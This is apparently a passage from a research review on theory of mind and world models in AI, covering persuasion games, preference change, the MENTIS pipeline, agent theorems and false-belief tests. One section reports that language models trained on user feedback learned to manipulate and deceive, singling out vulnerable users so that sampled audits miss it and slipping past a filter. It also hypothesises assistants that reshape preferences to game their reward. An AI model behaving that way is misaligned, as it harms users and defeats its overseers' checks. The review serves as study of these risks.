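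One remedy is to have the system predict the consequences of an action before taking it. In *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts an action, such as an offer in a negotiation. A second model predicts what would follow, including how the other person might interpret the offer, and the first model then revises its draft. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the partner on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of simulated social encounters in which each side has a private goal. An evaluator rated how well the agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10.

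The extra prediction raised scores in most combinations of models, by up to 18%, but lowered them in a few. GPT-4.1 was a much better agent than Llama 4 (6.04 versus 4.52), but the two were almost equally useful as sources of predictions (6.34 and 6.36). So here too, the model that acted better was not better at predicting reactions. Scores improved more in competitive encounters than in cooperative ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the prediction gives the agent information about its opponent's goals, and they cite a 2026 follow-up, SOTOPIA-ToM, as more direct evidence that reasoning about mental states helps when the two sides hold different information.

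With this method, the agent evaluates an action by its likely result one step ahead. It doesn't separately count what it would learn from the reaction, so it gives no extra weight to a question that would help three turns later.

### Choosing what to ask and what to tell

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents a game that requires such questions. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four.

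In each game, the target starts out preferring a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. It switches to the persuader's choice if it learns only two particular facts, but picks a third proposal if it learns everything. The persuader can't lie, so it can win only by revealing those two facts and withholding the rest.

The target was a computer program that always chose the best proposal given its values and the facts it had. It answered questions honestly but never volunteered information. In one version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in the other it had to ask.

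When the information was visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22% of theirs. When it was hidden, people won 29%, while o1-preview did not reliably beat the researchers' 10% allowance for luck. Its exact score was either 10% or 18%, based on the paper's comparisons.

The messages help explain the difference. In the hidden version, o1-preview gave away 2.3 facts on average in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. In about 40% of their games, people asked about everything the target knew and valued, and no language model did so in more than 23%. The people were far from expert, though. Some never won, and on average they did no better when they could see the answers, which suggests that many found the game confusing.

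Moore and colleagues conclude that language models lack the causal model of other minds that people use, but their further tests point to a narrower problem. After seeing an example of a successful game, o1-preview won 60% of its games in the hidden version. It won 80% when given an explicit choice on each turn between asking and telling. Each test had only 20 games, but the gains are large. Evidently o1-preview could use the answers once it had them, but mostly failed to recognize that it should ask. Weaker models asked many more questions under the same changes and still didn't win more often, so asking wasn't their only difficulty.

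*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the team's earlier experiment with o3, a newer OpenAI model. o3 won 65% of games when the target's knowledge and values were visible and 6% when they were hidden. In the hidden games, it asked an average of 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5. In the kitchen example, this would be like fetching things without finding out what Anna wanted.

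### Persuading people without modelling them

The 2026 study then replaced the program with people. In a second experiment, human targets were assigned values and received a bonus for choosing well according to those values. In a third, targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target chose what the persuader wanted.

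| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and values visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 22 | 29 |
| Program | o3 | 65 | 6 |
| People with assigned values | People | 35 | 34 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 66 | 51 |
| People with their own values | People | 54 | 37 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94 | 43 |

With human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition, although its lead was statistically clear only when the information was visible. In the hidden games it asked fewer questions than before, about 0.4 per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. Moore and colleagues calculated how the program would have responded to the same messages. In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the program 2% of the time.

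In the second experiment, people's choices were never worse than the program's by the values they had been given, and in 19% of games they were better. This is partly because people cooperate. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while a person could do the persuader a favour without ending up worse off. People also volunteered information, such as by asking which option was best for the environment, which revealed to o3 what they cared about.

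In the third experiment, o3 had a further advantage because it could change what people valued as well as what they knew. It presented about five facts per game whether or not it could see the target's values. Moore and colleagues suggest that it may have drawn on familiar arguments about the topic, or learned that longer messages tend to succeed. An argument that works on most people can succeed even if the persuader knows nothing about the person it is addressing, so successful persuasion is poor evidence that the persuader has modelled that person.

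The results don't show that o3 can't model a person either. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that its failure with the program could reflect trouble with long plans or with a partner that gives so little feedback. o3 also did much better with people's own values when it could see them (94%) than when it couldn't (43%), though the 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers discarded 224 of the 422 games in that experiment because the target's initial choice didn't match the values inferred from the survey. When they relaxed this rule, the difference between the two conditions was no longer significant.

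### When interaction changes what people want

A persuader who changes someone's values also changes what a mental world model is supposed to represent. This can happen without any intention to persuade. For example, asking Anna whether she would like a biscuit may make her want one.

Interaction becomes a hazard when a system is rewarded for matching people's preferences and can also influence those preferences. Suppose Anna wants her mug and a biscuit equally often, and the robot can't tell which she wants on a given evening. Guessing then scores 0 on average. If the robot leaves the open biscuit tin on the counter every day until she wants biscuits 95% of the time, guessing a biscuit scores 0.90. The robot would earn the same score by asking her each time, but it has made her easier to predict instead of finding out what she wants.

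The 2016 definition of an assistance game excludes this problem because it treats what the person wants, θ, as fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since the assistant's reward depends on what the person really wants rather than on whether they approve. This is an advantage over training on ratings, but only while there is a settled fact about what the person wants. The details of the reward also matter. When Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for its own correct blocks, they warned that it might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place more blocks itself.

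Micah Carroll and colleagues study the case where θ can change in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, the person's reward function is part of the state, and the system's actions can alter it. "Do what Anna wants" then has several meanings:

- Serving the preferences she has at each moment rewards the robot for giving her tastes that are easy to satisfy.
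- Serving the preferences she had at the start removes that reward, but the robot will keep bringing biscuits after she has decided to cut down.
- Serving the preferences she would have had without the robot allows her to change her own mind. It requires a counterfactual about her that nobody can check, and it counts against changes she would welcome, such as learning to enjoy cooking.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for. They find that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or makes the system too cautious to be useful, and they doubt that a simple solution exists.

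Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested a related danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, so checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

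Unlike o3's broad arguments, this behaviour depends on who the user is, but it doesn't require a detailed model of that person. A few cues in the conversation could be enough to identify a vulnerable user. The users were themselves language models, so the study shows what this kind of training can reward but not how often the behaviour would work on real people.

Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out manipulative conversations. These measures sometimes helped, but in other cases the models learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed. An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2022), tries to catch the problem before a system reaches real users. The proposed method trains a model of how users' preferences change, predicts the shift that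 a new recommendation policy would cause, and penalises policies that shift preferences too far from a baseline considered safe. Designers therefore need a good forecast of how preferences change and must decide which changes are acceptable.

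## Whether an explicit model of mental states is needed

In the kitchen examples, Ben and the robot work from an explicit list of things that Anna might believe or want. A programmer can give a system such a list, but a neural network that learns to predict behaviour doesn't have one unless somebody adds it. Whether this is a disadvantage depends on what the list would be used for.

Fung and colleagues call a mental world model essential for theory-of-mind reasoning. This is nearly trivial as they define the term, because a system can't attribute a belief without representing it somehow. It is less obvious that a system must represent beliefs to predict what people will do or to act well around them. Even if this isn't necessary, representing beliefs explicitly may be a convenient way to build such a system.

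### Information about a mind

Fei and Zhao give a short proof that physical facts are not enough to predict what a person will do. Suppose two situations are physically the same, but a person's mental state and likely action differ between them. A model that receives only the physical state has to make the same forecast for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. For example, the mug is in the cabinet and Anna is at the window in both, but she has seen Ben's reflection in only one.

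The proof is correct, but it only rules out a model that works from a snapshot. A model that also has a recording of the last ten minutes can check whether the reflection was visible to Anna, then predict whether she will choose the cabinet or the shelf, without any variable for her belief. So prediction requires information relevant to her mental state, but the proof doesn't show that a system has to store this information as beliefs.

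An agent can sometimes act well with much less than an explicit model of mental states. Fei and Zhao expect information about someone's mental state to be most valuable when three conditions all hold: the person sees only part of the situation, her mental state changes which action is useful or acceptable, and the action means something to her beyond its physical effect. If any of these is missing, they think a simpler model may be enough. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise says that world models in general only have to capture the properties that matter for their purpose.

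A separate reason to model mental states explicitly is that people can inspect and correct them. If a system keeps a readable entry for what it thinks Anna believes, an engineer can find the mistake when a prediction is wrong, and Anna can correct the entry herself. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a framework that continuously updates a record of one person's mental states, and lists readable intermediate steps as one of the framework's advantages. These benefits could justify explicit mental states even if a system without them predicted just as well.

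### A pipeline with a place for mental states

Fei and Zhao tested their claim with MENTIS, a pipeline that prompts an existing language model to work in stages, without any further training:

1. It turns a story, a set of images or a video into a structured record of the physical state and of people's beliefs, goals, emotions and social norms.
2. It works out what the person in question can see, hear and infer, and leaves out what she has no way of knowing.
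3. It splits each action she could take into its physical carrier and its mental content.
4. For each action, it predicts the next physical state and the next mental state.
5. It scores each result for whether the action fits the person's beliefs and goals, whether it is physically possible, and whether it is socially appropriate.
6. A fixed rule outside the language model picks the action with the highest score.

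The test has 448 fictional scenes, each with six possible actions. In one scene, Amy has an unfinished painting on her desk. Lisa, who thinks Amy has finished for the day, has dropped a sports bag on the chair in front of it. Earlier that week, Lisa told Amy to ask before moving her things. Amy could move the bag herself or ask Lisa to do it. Both would clear the chair, but the correct answer is to ask.

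The table gives average F1 scores for eight language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In this test, F1 is close to the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| The six options without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 |
| Six attempts at reasoning, then a majority vote | 77.9 |
| Free-text notes on the situation, then an answer | 80.3 |
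| Structured notes on the physical and mental state, then an answer | 82.6 |
| Full pipeline | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

Fei and Zhao also ran ablations, in which they removed one part of the pipeline to measure what it contributes. The average fell to 75.8 without the mental state and to 71.4 without the physical state. It fell to 81.5 when the pipeline predicted the physical and mental changes independently. These results were in the same order for all eight models.

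To find the weakest stage, they replaced the pipeline's output at each stage with the correct version, using the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.7 with the ordinary pipeline. Supplying the correct next states raised the score by 3.5 points, the correct current state by 2.8, the correct view of what the person knows by 1.7, and the original wording of the actions by 0.7. All four together raised it by 6.3 points, less than the sum of the separate gains, because an error in reading the scene also causes errors in predicting what follows.

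Fei and Zhao conclude that simulating change is the main bottleneck. This is plausible, but the correct next states may also reveal part of the answer, because annotators wrote them for the answer key. In Amy's scene, the state after the right action records relief, while the state after moving the bag records a broken rule and a damaged relationship, so a scorer given both descriptions hardly needs to reason about Amy.

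### Why the ablations are weak evidence of necessity

Fei and Zhao say the results prove their central claim, that predicting human decisions requires explicit mental modelling. But the pipeline scored 75.8 without mental states, while the same language models scored 77.9 by voting, with no pipeline. If the ablation showed how a system performs without explicit mental states, voting should have scored no higher than 75.8.

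The likely reason is that the pipeline's final scorer doesn't read the story, only the output of the earlier stages. Removing the mental state therefore also removes Lisa's request, which a language model that answers directly can still read in the story. The ablation shows that the scorer needs information about people's minds, but not that this information has to come as separate variables.

A fairer test would let every version read the story and vary only what each one writes down before answering. The versions with notes come close to this, so they are better evidence for Fei and Zhao's view. Even free-text notes beat voting by 2.4 points, probably with less computation. But the notes cover both physical and mental facts, and no version had notes on physical facts alone, so it is unclear how much the mental facts add.

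It is also unclear whether voting used as much computation as the pipeline. Fei and Zhao argue that extra computation can't explain the pipeline's lead because voting uses six attempts. But the pipeline makes twelve predictions, one physical and one mental for each of six actions, and also parses the scene and scores the results. Fei and Zhao logged how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) each method used but don't publish the totals. Extra votes might not help much, since going from one attempt to six added only 3.3 points. A model could instead use the extra computation to check its answer against the story.

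The comparison with voting also weakens the argument based on Fei and Zhao's report that the pipeline helps most in interpersonal scenes, where hidden mental states matter most. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Sol and adds the pipeline's lead over voting.

| Kind of scene | Direct answer | Voting | Full pipeline | Lead over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 66.5 | 85.2 | 92.9 | 7.7 |
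| Objects and resources | 74.0 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 5.8 |
| Space and perception | 71.0 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 7.5 |
| Risks and norms | 70.0 | 82.3 | 89.7 | 7.4 |

The pipeline scores 26.4 points higher than direct answers in interpersonal scenes and 14.0 points higher in scenes about objects. Its lead over voting is almost the same in three of the four categories. Most of the extra gain in interpersonal scenes therefore comes from reasoning before answering, which voting also includes.

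The test and the method also come from the same scheme. The correct answers rest on annotations that use the pipeline's own categories, and both the scorer and the test reward social appropriateness. Fei and Zhao describe the task as picking the person's most likely next action, but the question about Amy is what she *should* do, and they chose the best defensible action as each correct answer. If Amy is tired, she might well just shove the bag aside. People's score of 98.5 therefore shows that they agree on the best answer, not that they can predict what somebody will do. The scenes also end after one step, the options are given in advance, and nobody interacts.

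One result does favour explicit structure. The pipeline beat voting by 11.7 points with GPT-4.1, the weakest model, and by 7.1 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-4.1 also had more errors to correct. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the pipeline made about 44% fewer errors than voting with GPT-4.1 and 43% fewer with GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the proportional benefit was so similar, the smaller lead with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't suggest, on this test at least, that better models will soon do without the pipeline.

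### Writing down who saw what

Zhou and colleagues tried a simpler method on existing question sets, which makes their results easier to interpret. Without being given the question, a language model reads a story and writes a record of each step, listing the state of the surroundings, what each person observes and does, and sometimes what they think. A second model then answers the question using both the story and the record, so it still has any details the record omits.

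The record improved accuracy in 30 of 35 combinations of model and question set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the seven models and for o3 alone, which was the strongest model on most of the sets. The FANToM figures are again for whole conversations.

| Question set | Average without record | Average with record | o3 without record | o3 with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
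| ToMi | 87.3 | 92.5 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| Reworded ToMi | 83.7 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| Hi-ToM | 74.9 | 77.4 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| FANToM | 38.5 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| MMToM-QA | 57.0 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 73.5 |

The average gain on Hi-ToM is so small that it could be due to chance. o3 did slightly worse with the record on two sets where it had already scored above 90%, but it gained almost 10 points on FANToM, where it had the most room to improve.

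Writing a good record and reasoning from it seem to be partly separate skills. o3-mini answered questions less accurately than o1, yet its records raised o1's score on the reworded ToMi from 83.5% to 94.3%, slightly more than o1's own records did. A plain bulleted list worked as well as a structured data file. GPT-4o also answered the same questions more accurately with the record than with AutoToM or thought-tracing, which make more calls to the language model.

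Part of the gain may come from extra instructions that the records passed on to the answering model. The model that wrote the records was told the artificial rules of each question set, for example that characters in ToMi notice everything in their location. The published prompt for the answering model doesn't include these rules.

The paper's abstract attributes the gains to modelling hidden mental states explicitly, but the ablations in its main text don't test this. They change the format, the writer of the record and the size of the answering model, but none removes only the mental states. Much of the record concerns what each person observed. In the kitchen example, it would include the fact that Anna was looking at the street while Ben moved the mug, and the answering model could infer from this where Anna believes the mug is. These results support recording who saw what, but they don't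 show whether recording beliefs as well helps.

The benefit is also less reliable when models have to act. Zhou and colleagues asked models to summarise meetings without revealing private information to people who shouldn't have it. The record helped four of the seven models. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 57.5% to 74.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 83.5% to 78.5%.

### Theorems about agents and world models

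Another argument for necessity is mathematical and doesn't depend on any particular system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues wanted to answer the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from reacting to it directly.

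The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The agent sees the whole state. For any goal made of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its allowed shortfall. The theorem places no conditions on how the agent works or was trained.

The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a cabinet door sticks, and a robot's pulls open it 70% of the time. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most k times in ten pulls, or it opens more than k times. The robot has to commit to one with its first move. When k is 6, a robot that chooses well picks "more than 6", which has a probability of 0.65. When k is 7, it picks "at most 7", which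 has a probability of 0.62. From this switch alone, we can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time.

Longer goals give a more precise estimate. If p is the true probability of some transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is as successful as the best possible agent, and at most 0.14 if it is only half as successful. By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate goals may need no model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the transition probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if it always acts optimally.

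An earlier, related paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), showed that an agent that copes with changes to the environment itself must have learned a causal model of how its data arise. Coping with such changes requires more knowledge than reaching new goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a light in a kitchen cabinet comes on whenever the door opens. A robot that knows only that the two go together can reach any goal in that kitchen. But if an electrician disconnects the light, the robot has to know whether the door controls the light or the light controls the door.

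### Why a world model need not contain beliefs

If people are part of the environment, an agent that reaches its goals among them must have learned something about how they behave, but it need not store their beliefs and goals separately. One robot might work out what Anna believes and wants, then predict where she will go. Another might calculate the probability that she will go to each place directly from what has happened in the kitchen. If both robots make the same predictions and choose equally well, the method in the proof recovers the same model from each.

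The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it doesn't cover the hard part of the kitchen scene, which is inferring what Anna believes. If her belief is part of the state, the robot can simply see it. If it isn't, the present state no longer determines how likely each next state is, because Anna's next step depends on what she saw earlier. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that simpler goals are enough for the proof. The extended theorem is closer to Anna's kitchen, but a model of a partly hidden environment can still take many forms.

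Even a complete model of Anna's behaviour would not identify her beliefs and goals, because the ordinary Anna and the contrary one produce the same transitions. This is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

The causal theorem gives more support to mental variables. A robot that can still predict Anna when a mirror, a message or a lie changes what she knows must have learned how such things affect where she goes. If there are ten ways Anna can learn where the mug is and ten things she might then do, learning a separate link for each combination takes 100 links. With a single variable for her belief, the robot needs only 20, ten leading into the variable and ten leading out. It has less to learn and can handle combinations it has never seen.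 This is a good reason to expect an efficient predictor to contain something like a belief, though it is not a proof.

### The case for leaving mental states implicit

People who doubt that engineers need to build in mental variables can accept all of this. They think a large network that learns from enough human behaviour will find whatever summary of a person predicts best. That summary may resemble beliefs and goals, or it may use categories that have no English names. A fixed list of categories would then only limit the network. Liu and colleagues ask the related question of why researchers study physical and mental world models separately when the human brain seems to handle both with one model.

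The pipelines provide some evidence for this view. MENTIS adds no knowledge about people to the language model it prompts. When the model writes that Lisa thinks Amy has finished painting, it has inferred this from the story, so it could already make the inference. The pipeline makes the model write the inference down and then use it. A network could learn to do this internally, and researchers have found states inside language models that appear to represent characters' beliefs.

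A written record can also introduce mistakes. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 questions that o1 got wrong despite having such a record, and traced about 80% of the failures to errors in the record. About 8% came purely from bad reasoning about a correct record.

Current video generators are less encouraging. *MindWorldBench* (2026) tested eleven models that generate video from a still image, to see whether the people shown would act on their mental states. The models did fairly well on visual quality and common-sense plausibility but much worse at making people act on their intentions, and they had trouble when the test changed what a person believed. The paper concludes that video generation needs mental-state modelling. But the same models also failed to keep track of the physical world, and nobody takes this to mean that engineers must program each object by hand. The models may just need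 more or better training.

### Results that would decide the question

An experiment could separate the two views by giving one language model the same stories and the same amount of computation in four conditions, varying only the notes it writes. The model would write down physical facts in the first condition, what each person saw and heard in the second, and what each person believes and wants in the third. The fourth would not restrict how the model used its computation. The correct answers should come from what people really did, or from simulated characters whose beliefs and goals the researchers had programmed.

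If notes on beliefs and goals produced better predictions than the other conditions, and continued to do so as models improved, explicit mental states would help prediction in a way that extra computation can't replace. If the free condition caught up, explicit mental states would be convenient but not necessary. The most informative cases would involve someone learning a fact in an unfamiliar way. For example, Anna might work out that the mug has moved because she hears it clink against the biscuit tin. A predictor that has learned only separate links should fail in such cases more often than one with a general notion of what Anna believes.

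Accuracy would still not show whether a system uses its notes. Fei and Zhao suggest editing a belief, a norm or what somebody can see, then checking whether the predictions change to match. If MENTIS gave the same answer after someone deleted Lisa's request from its notes, it would not be using them as Fei and Zhao claim. They also define a measure for correct answers that rest on a wrong account of the situation, but they report only the final scores.

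The same editing test applies to a network without notes, although researchers first have to find the internal state to edit. Suppose one such state changed whenever Anna learned where the mug was, however she learned it, and editing that state changed every prediction about her. Good prediction would then involve a separate representation of her belief, which training had produced without anyone designing it.

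## Behavioural tests and what they can show

In most tests for theory of mind, researchers describe or show a situation, ask what somebody will think or do, and check the answer without looking inside the system. The best-known test of this kind comes from developmental psychology, and Anna's trip to the shelf is a version of it.

### The false-belief test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983 to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the most familiar version, the Sally-Anne test, in 1985. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. Most four-year-olds choose the basket, while most three-year-olds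 choose the box.

The answer is informative only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child who thought about Sally's belief and a child who thought only about where the marble was would both say "the basket". Once Anne moves the marble, their answers differ. The example of Anna's mug separates two kinds of system in the same way.

A good test also includes stories in which the belief is true, because a system that assumed everybody was mistaken would otherwise get full marks. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, o1 did much worse on true beliefs than on false ones.

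### Passing the test and failing altered versions

Language models began to pass false-belief tests in 2023. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews this history. Michal Kosinski tested 11 models, and GPT-4 solved 75% of his tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. He concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tests don't measure it. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

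Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that a small change to a story could undo this success. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so after reading the label she should believe the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. Models that had passed the original test still predicted that Sam would believe the label, although she could now see the popcorn.

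This suggests that the models had learned the usual pattern of such stories. However, Ullman had assumed that the changes were trivial for people, and human participants also did worse when Strachan and colleagues gave them altered stories, though not nearly as badly as the models.

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from mixing up two questions: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Most of the favourable studies address the first question, while the altered stories are aimed at the second.

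They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal sees its reflection with a red dot on its forehead. Touching its own forehead counts as evidence that the animal recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but this wouldn't show that the test is useless for animals. The same reasoning resolves Kosinski's dilemma, since a test can work for children even if a machine can pass it by a different method.

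### Following people and following beliefs

A model may also pass a well-known test because it has seen the answers in training. Getachew and Saparov (2025) try to avoid this in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* with StorySim, a program that generates new stories. A researcher specifies a few key events. For example, Bob sees Alice go to room 3, and she later moves to room 5 without his knowledge. The program fills in the rest with random movements, so a typical story consists of 100 sentences such as "Charlie enters room 2".

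GPT-4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 both scored 100% on the Sally-Anne story, but 75% and 87% respectively on random stories of the same length. Memorisation is a likely reason for the gap, but the random stories may also be harder to follow, because the rooms are numbered rather than named and the characters have no obvious reason to move between them.

The main experiment asks about the same event in three ways:

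- **Belief:** Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- **Tracking a person:** When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?
- **Tracking an object:** The question is the same, but the story is about objects that somebody moves from room to room.

In 2026, Getachew and Saparov tested several models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 family, on 100 stories. Every model did far worse on the belief questions than on the tracking questions. GPT-5.4 answered 81 of the 100 tracking questions correctly, but its score on the belief questions differed by only 9 percentage points from that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Twelve students who answered belief questions about StorySim stories averaged 96%.

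The comparison between people and objects is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, some models reason more accurately about people. But in the main experiment, the GPT and Qwen models did about equally well with both, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did much better with objects. These results give little support to the idea that models have a special ability to follow people.

Some of the gap between tracking and belief questions may come from an extra reasoning step rather than any special difficulty with minds. The tracking question specifies which event to look for, the moment when all three characters were together, but the model has to work this out itself to answer the belief question. A fairer control would ask about an outdated record, such as a photo of Alice in room 3 taken before she left. Psychologists already use outdated photos as a control for false beliefs, because both require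 keeping an old version of the facts separate from the current one.

Getachew and Saparov also describe tracking performance as an upper bound on belief performance. This fits the total scores but not every story. GPT-5.4 got 19 tracking questions wrong but answered 10 of the matching belief questions correctly. With six possible locations, guessing would get about three right. So either the model can sometimes find the answer to the belief question another way, or its answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

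In a comparison of four tasks, every model did worst at identifying goals. In one such question, Bob keeps entering rooms that Frank has just entered, and the model must say whom Bob is trying to follow. A short program could answer this by counting matching movements, without representing any goal. A question's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether it requires theory of mind.

These are the most recent results covered here on generated stories, but they are weak evidence about the best current systems, because OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4 and the paper doesn't report how much reasoning GPT-5.4 could do before it answered. The results do show that models that easily handle the short classic tests still had problems with long stories and nested beliefs in 2026.

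### Naming a belief and using it

A model may also correctly identify what somebody believes without using it to predict or judge what they do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable.

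The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models. Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
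| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Most of the models correctly answer that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but then often answer the other two questions as if she did. Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing, so the models must be making a systematic error. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When it was asked to reason step by step, its reasoning was that this was the safer response to a venomous snake, and it didn't consider that the neighbour didn't know the snake was there.

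The high scores on the first question are less impressive than they look. The main character in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the important fact, so a model that always answered "no" to this question would score 100%. This may explain how the very small Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% when the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored only 62.1%. Adding stories in which Mary has noticed the mould would show which models can tell whether she knows about it.

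The third question, "Was that reasonable?", is also ambiguous. It can mean "Did it make sense given what she knew?" or "Was it a good idea?" A model that takes it in the second sense will wrongly answer no because the crisps were mouldy, even if it has correctly inferred what Mary knew. The second question doesn't have this problem, so wrong answers to it are better evidence that models fail to use what they infer about her knowledge.

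Gu and colleagues then reminded three models of their own answers to the first question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting what people would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging that behaviour. GPT-4o's scores rose from 49.5% to 82.8% and from 15.3% to 42.2%. Step-by-step reasoning generally helped much less. Models newer than GPT-5, the newest in the study, may do better, but the results show that a model can answer a question about a belief correctly and then fail to use that answer in the next question.

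### A behaviour rule for every success

A system that passes all these tests might still be using rules about behaviour. The rule that people go back to where they last left a thing is enough to pass the classic false-belief test. Researchers who study animals have argued about such rules for decades, and Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised the problem for chimpanzee experiments in the early 2000s. In 2005, Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants might pass false-belief tests by using the rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

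The objection is hard to answer because a rule-follower can use the same evidence that Ben uses to infer Anna's belief, such as her facing the window. It can go directly from that evidence to the prediction that she will go to the shelf. If a new test adds another visible cue, another rule can cover that cue too.

### Learning from one's own blindfold

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way round this in 1998, building on earlier suggestions. The idea is to make two situations look exactly the same, so that only the subject's own past experience can tell them apart:

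1. The experimenter makes two blindfolds that look identical. One blocks the view, and the other can be seen through from the inside.
2. Each subject tries on one of them but never sees anybody else wear either kind.
3. The subject watches a person put on a blindfold of the same appearance while somebody moves or removes an object.
4. The person takes off the blindfold, and the experimenter records where the subject expects them to search.

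Both groups see the same person make the same movements, so a rule based on those movements would lead both groups to the same prediction. If the groups differ, they must be applying what they learned about their own view to somebody else's.

Atsushi Senju and colleagues tested 36 infants aged 18 months in 2011. Each infant first spent five minutes being shown toys and pictures with a blindfold held in front of their eyes. The blindfold was opaque for 18 of the infants and see-through for the other 18. The infants then watched a video in which a puppet put a toy in the left-hand box. A woman put on a blindfold, the puppet took the toy away, and the woman took the blindfold off. In the opaque group, 14 infants looked first towards the left, as if they expected her to search where the toy had been. Only 6 in the see-through group did so.

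*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye et al., 2019) adapted the test for 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Some apes learned that a fabric screen was opaque at close range, and others learned that it was see-through, although both screens looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a video in which an actor saw a person in an ape costume hide an object in a box. While the actor was behind the screen, the costumed figure moved the object to a second box, then took it away. The actor came back and reached between the two boxes for six seconds, and an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked.

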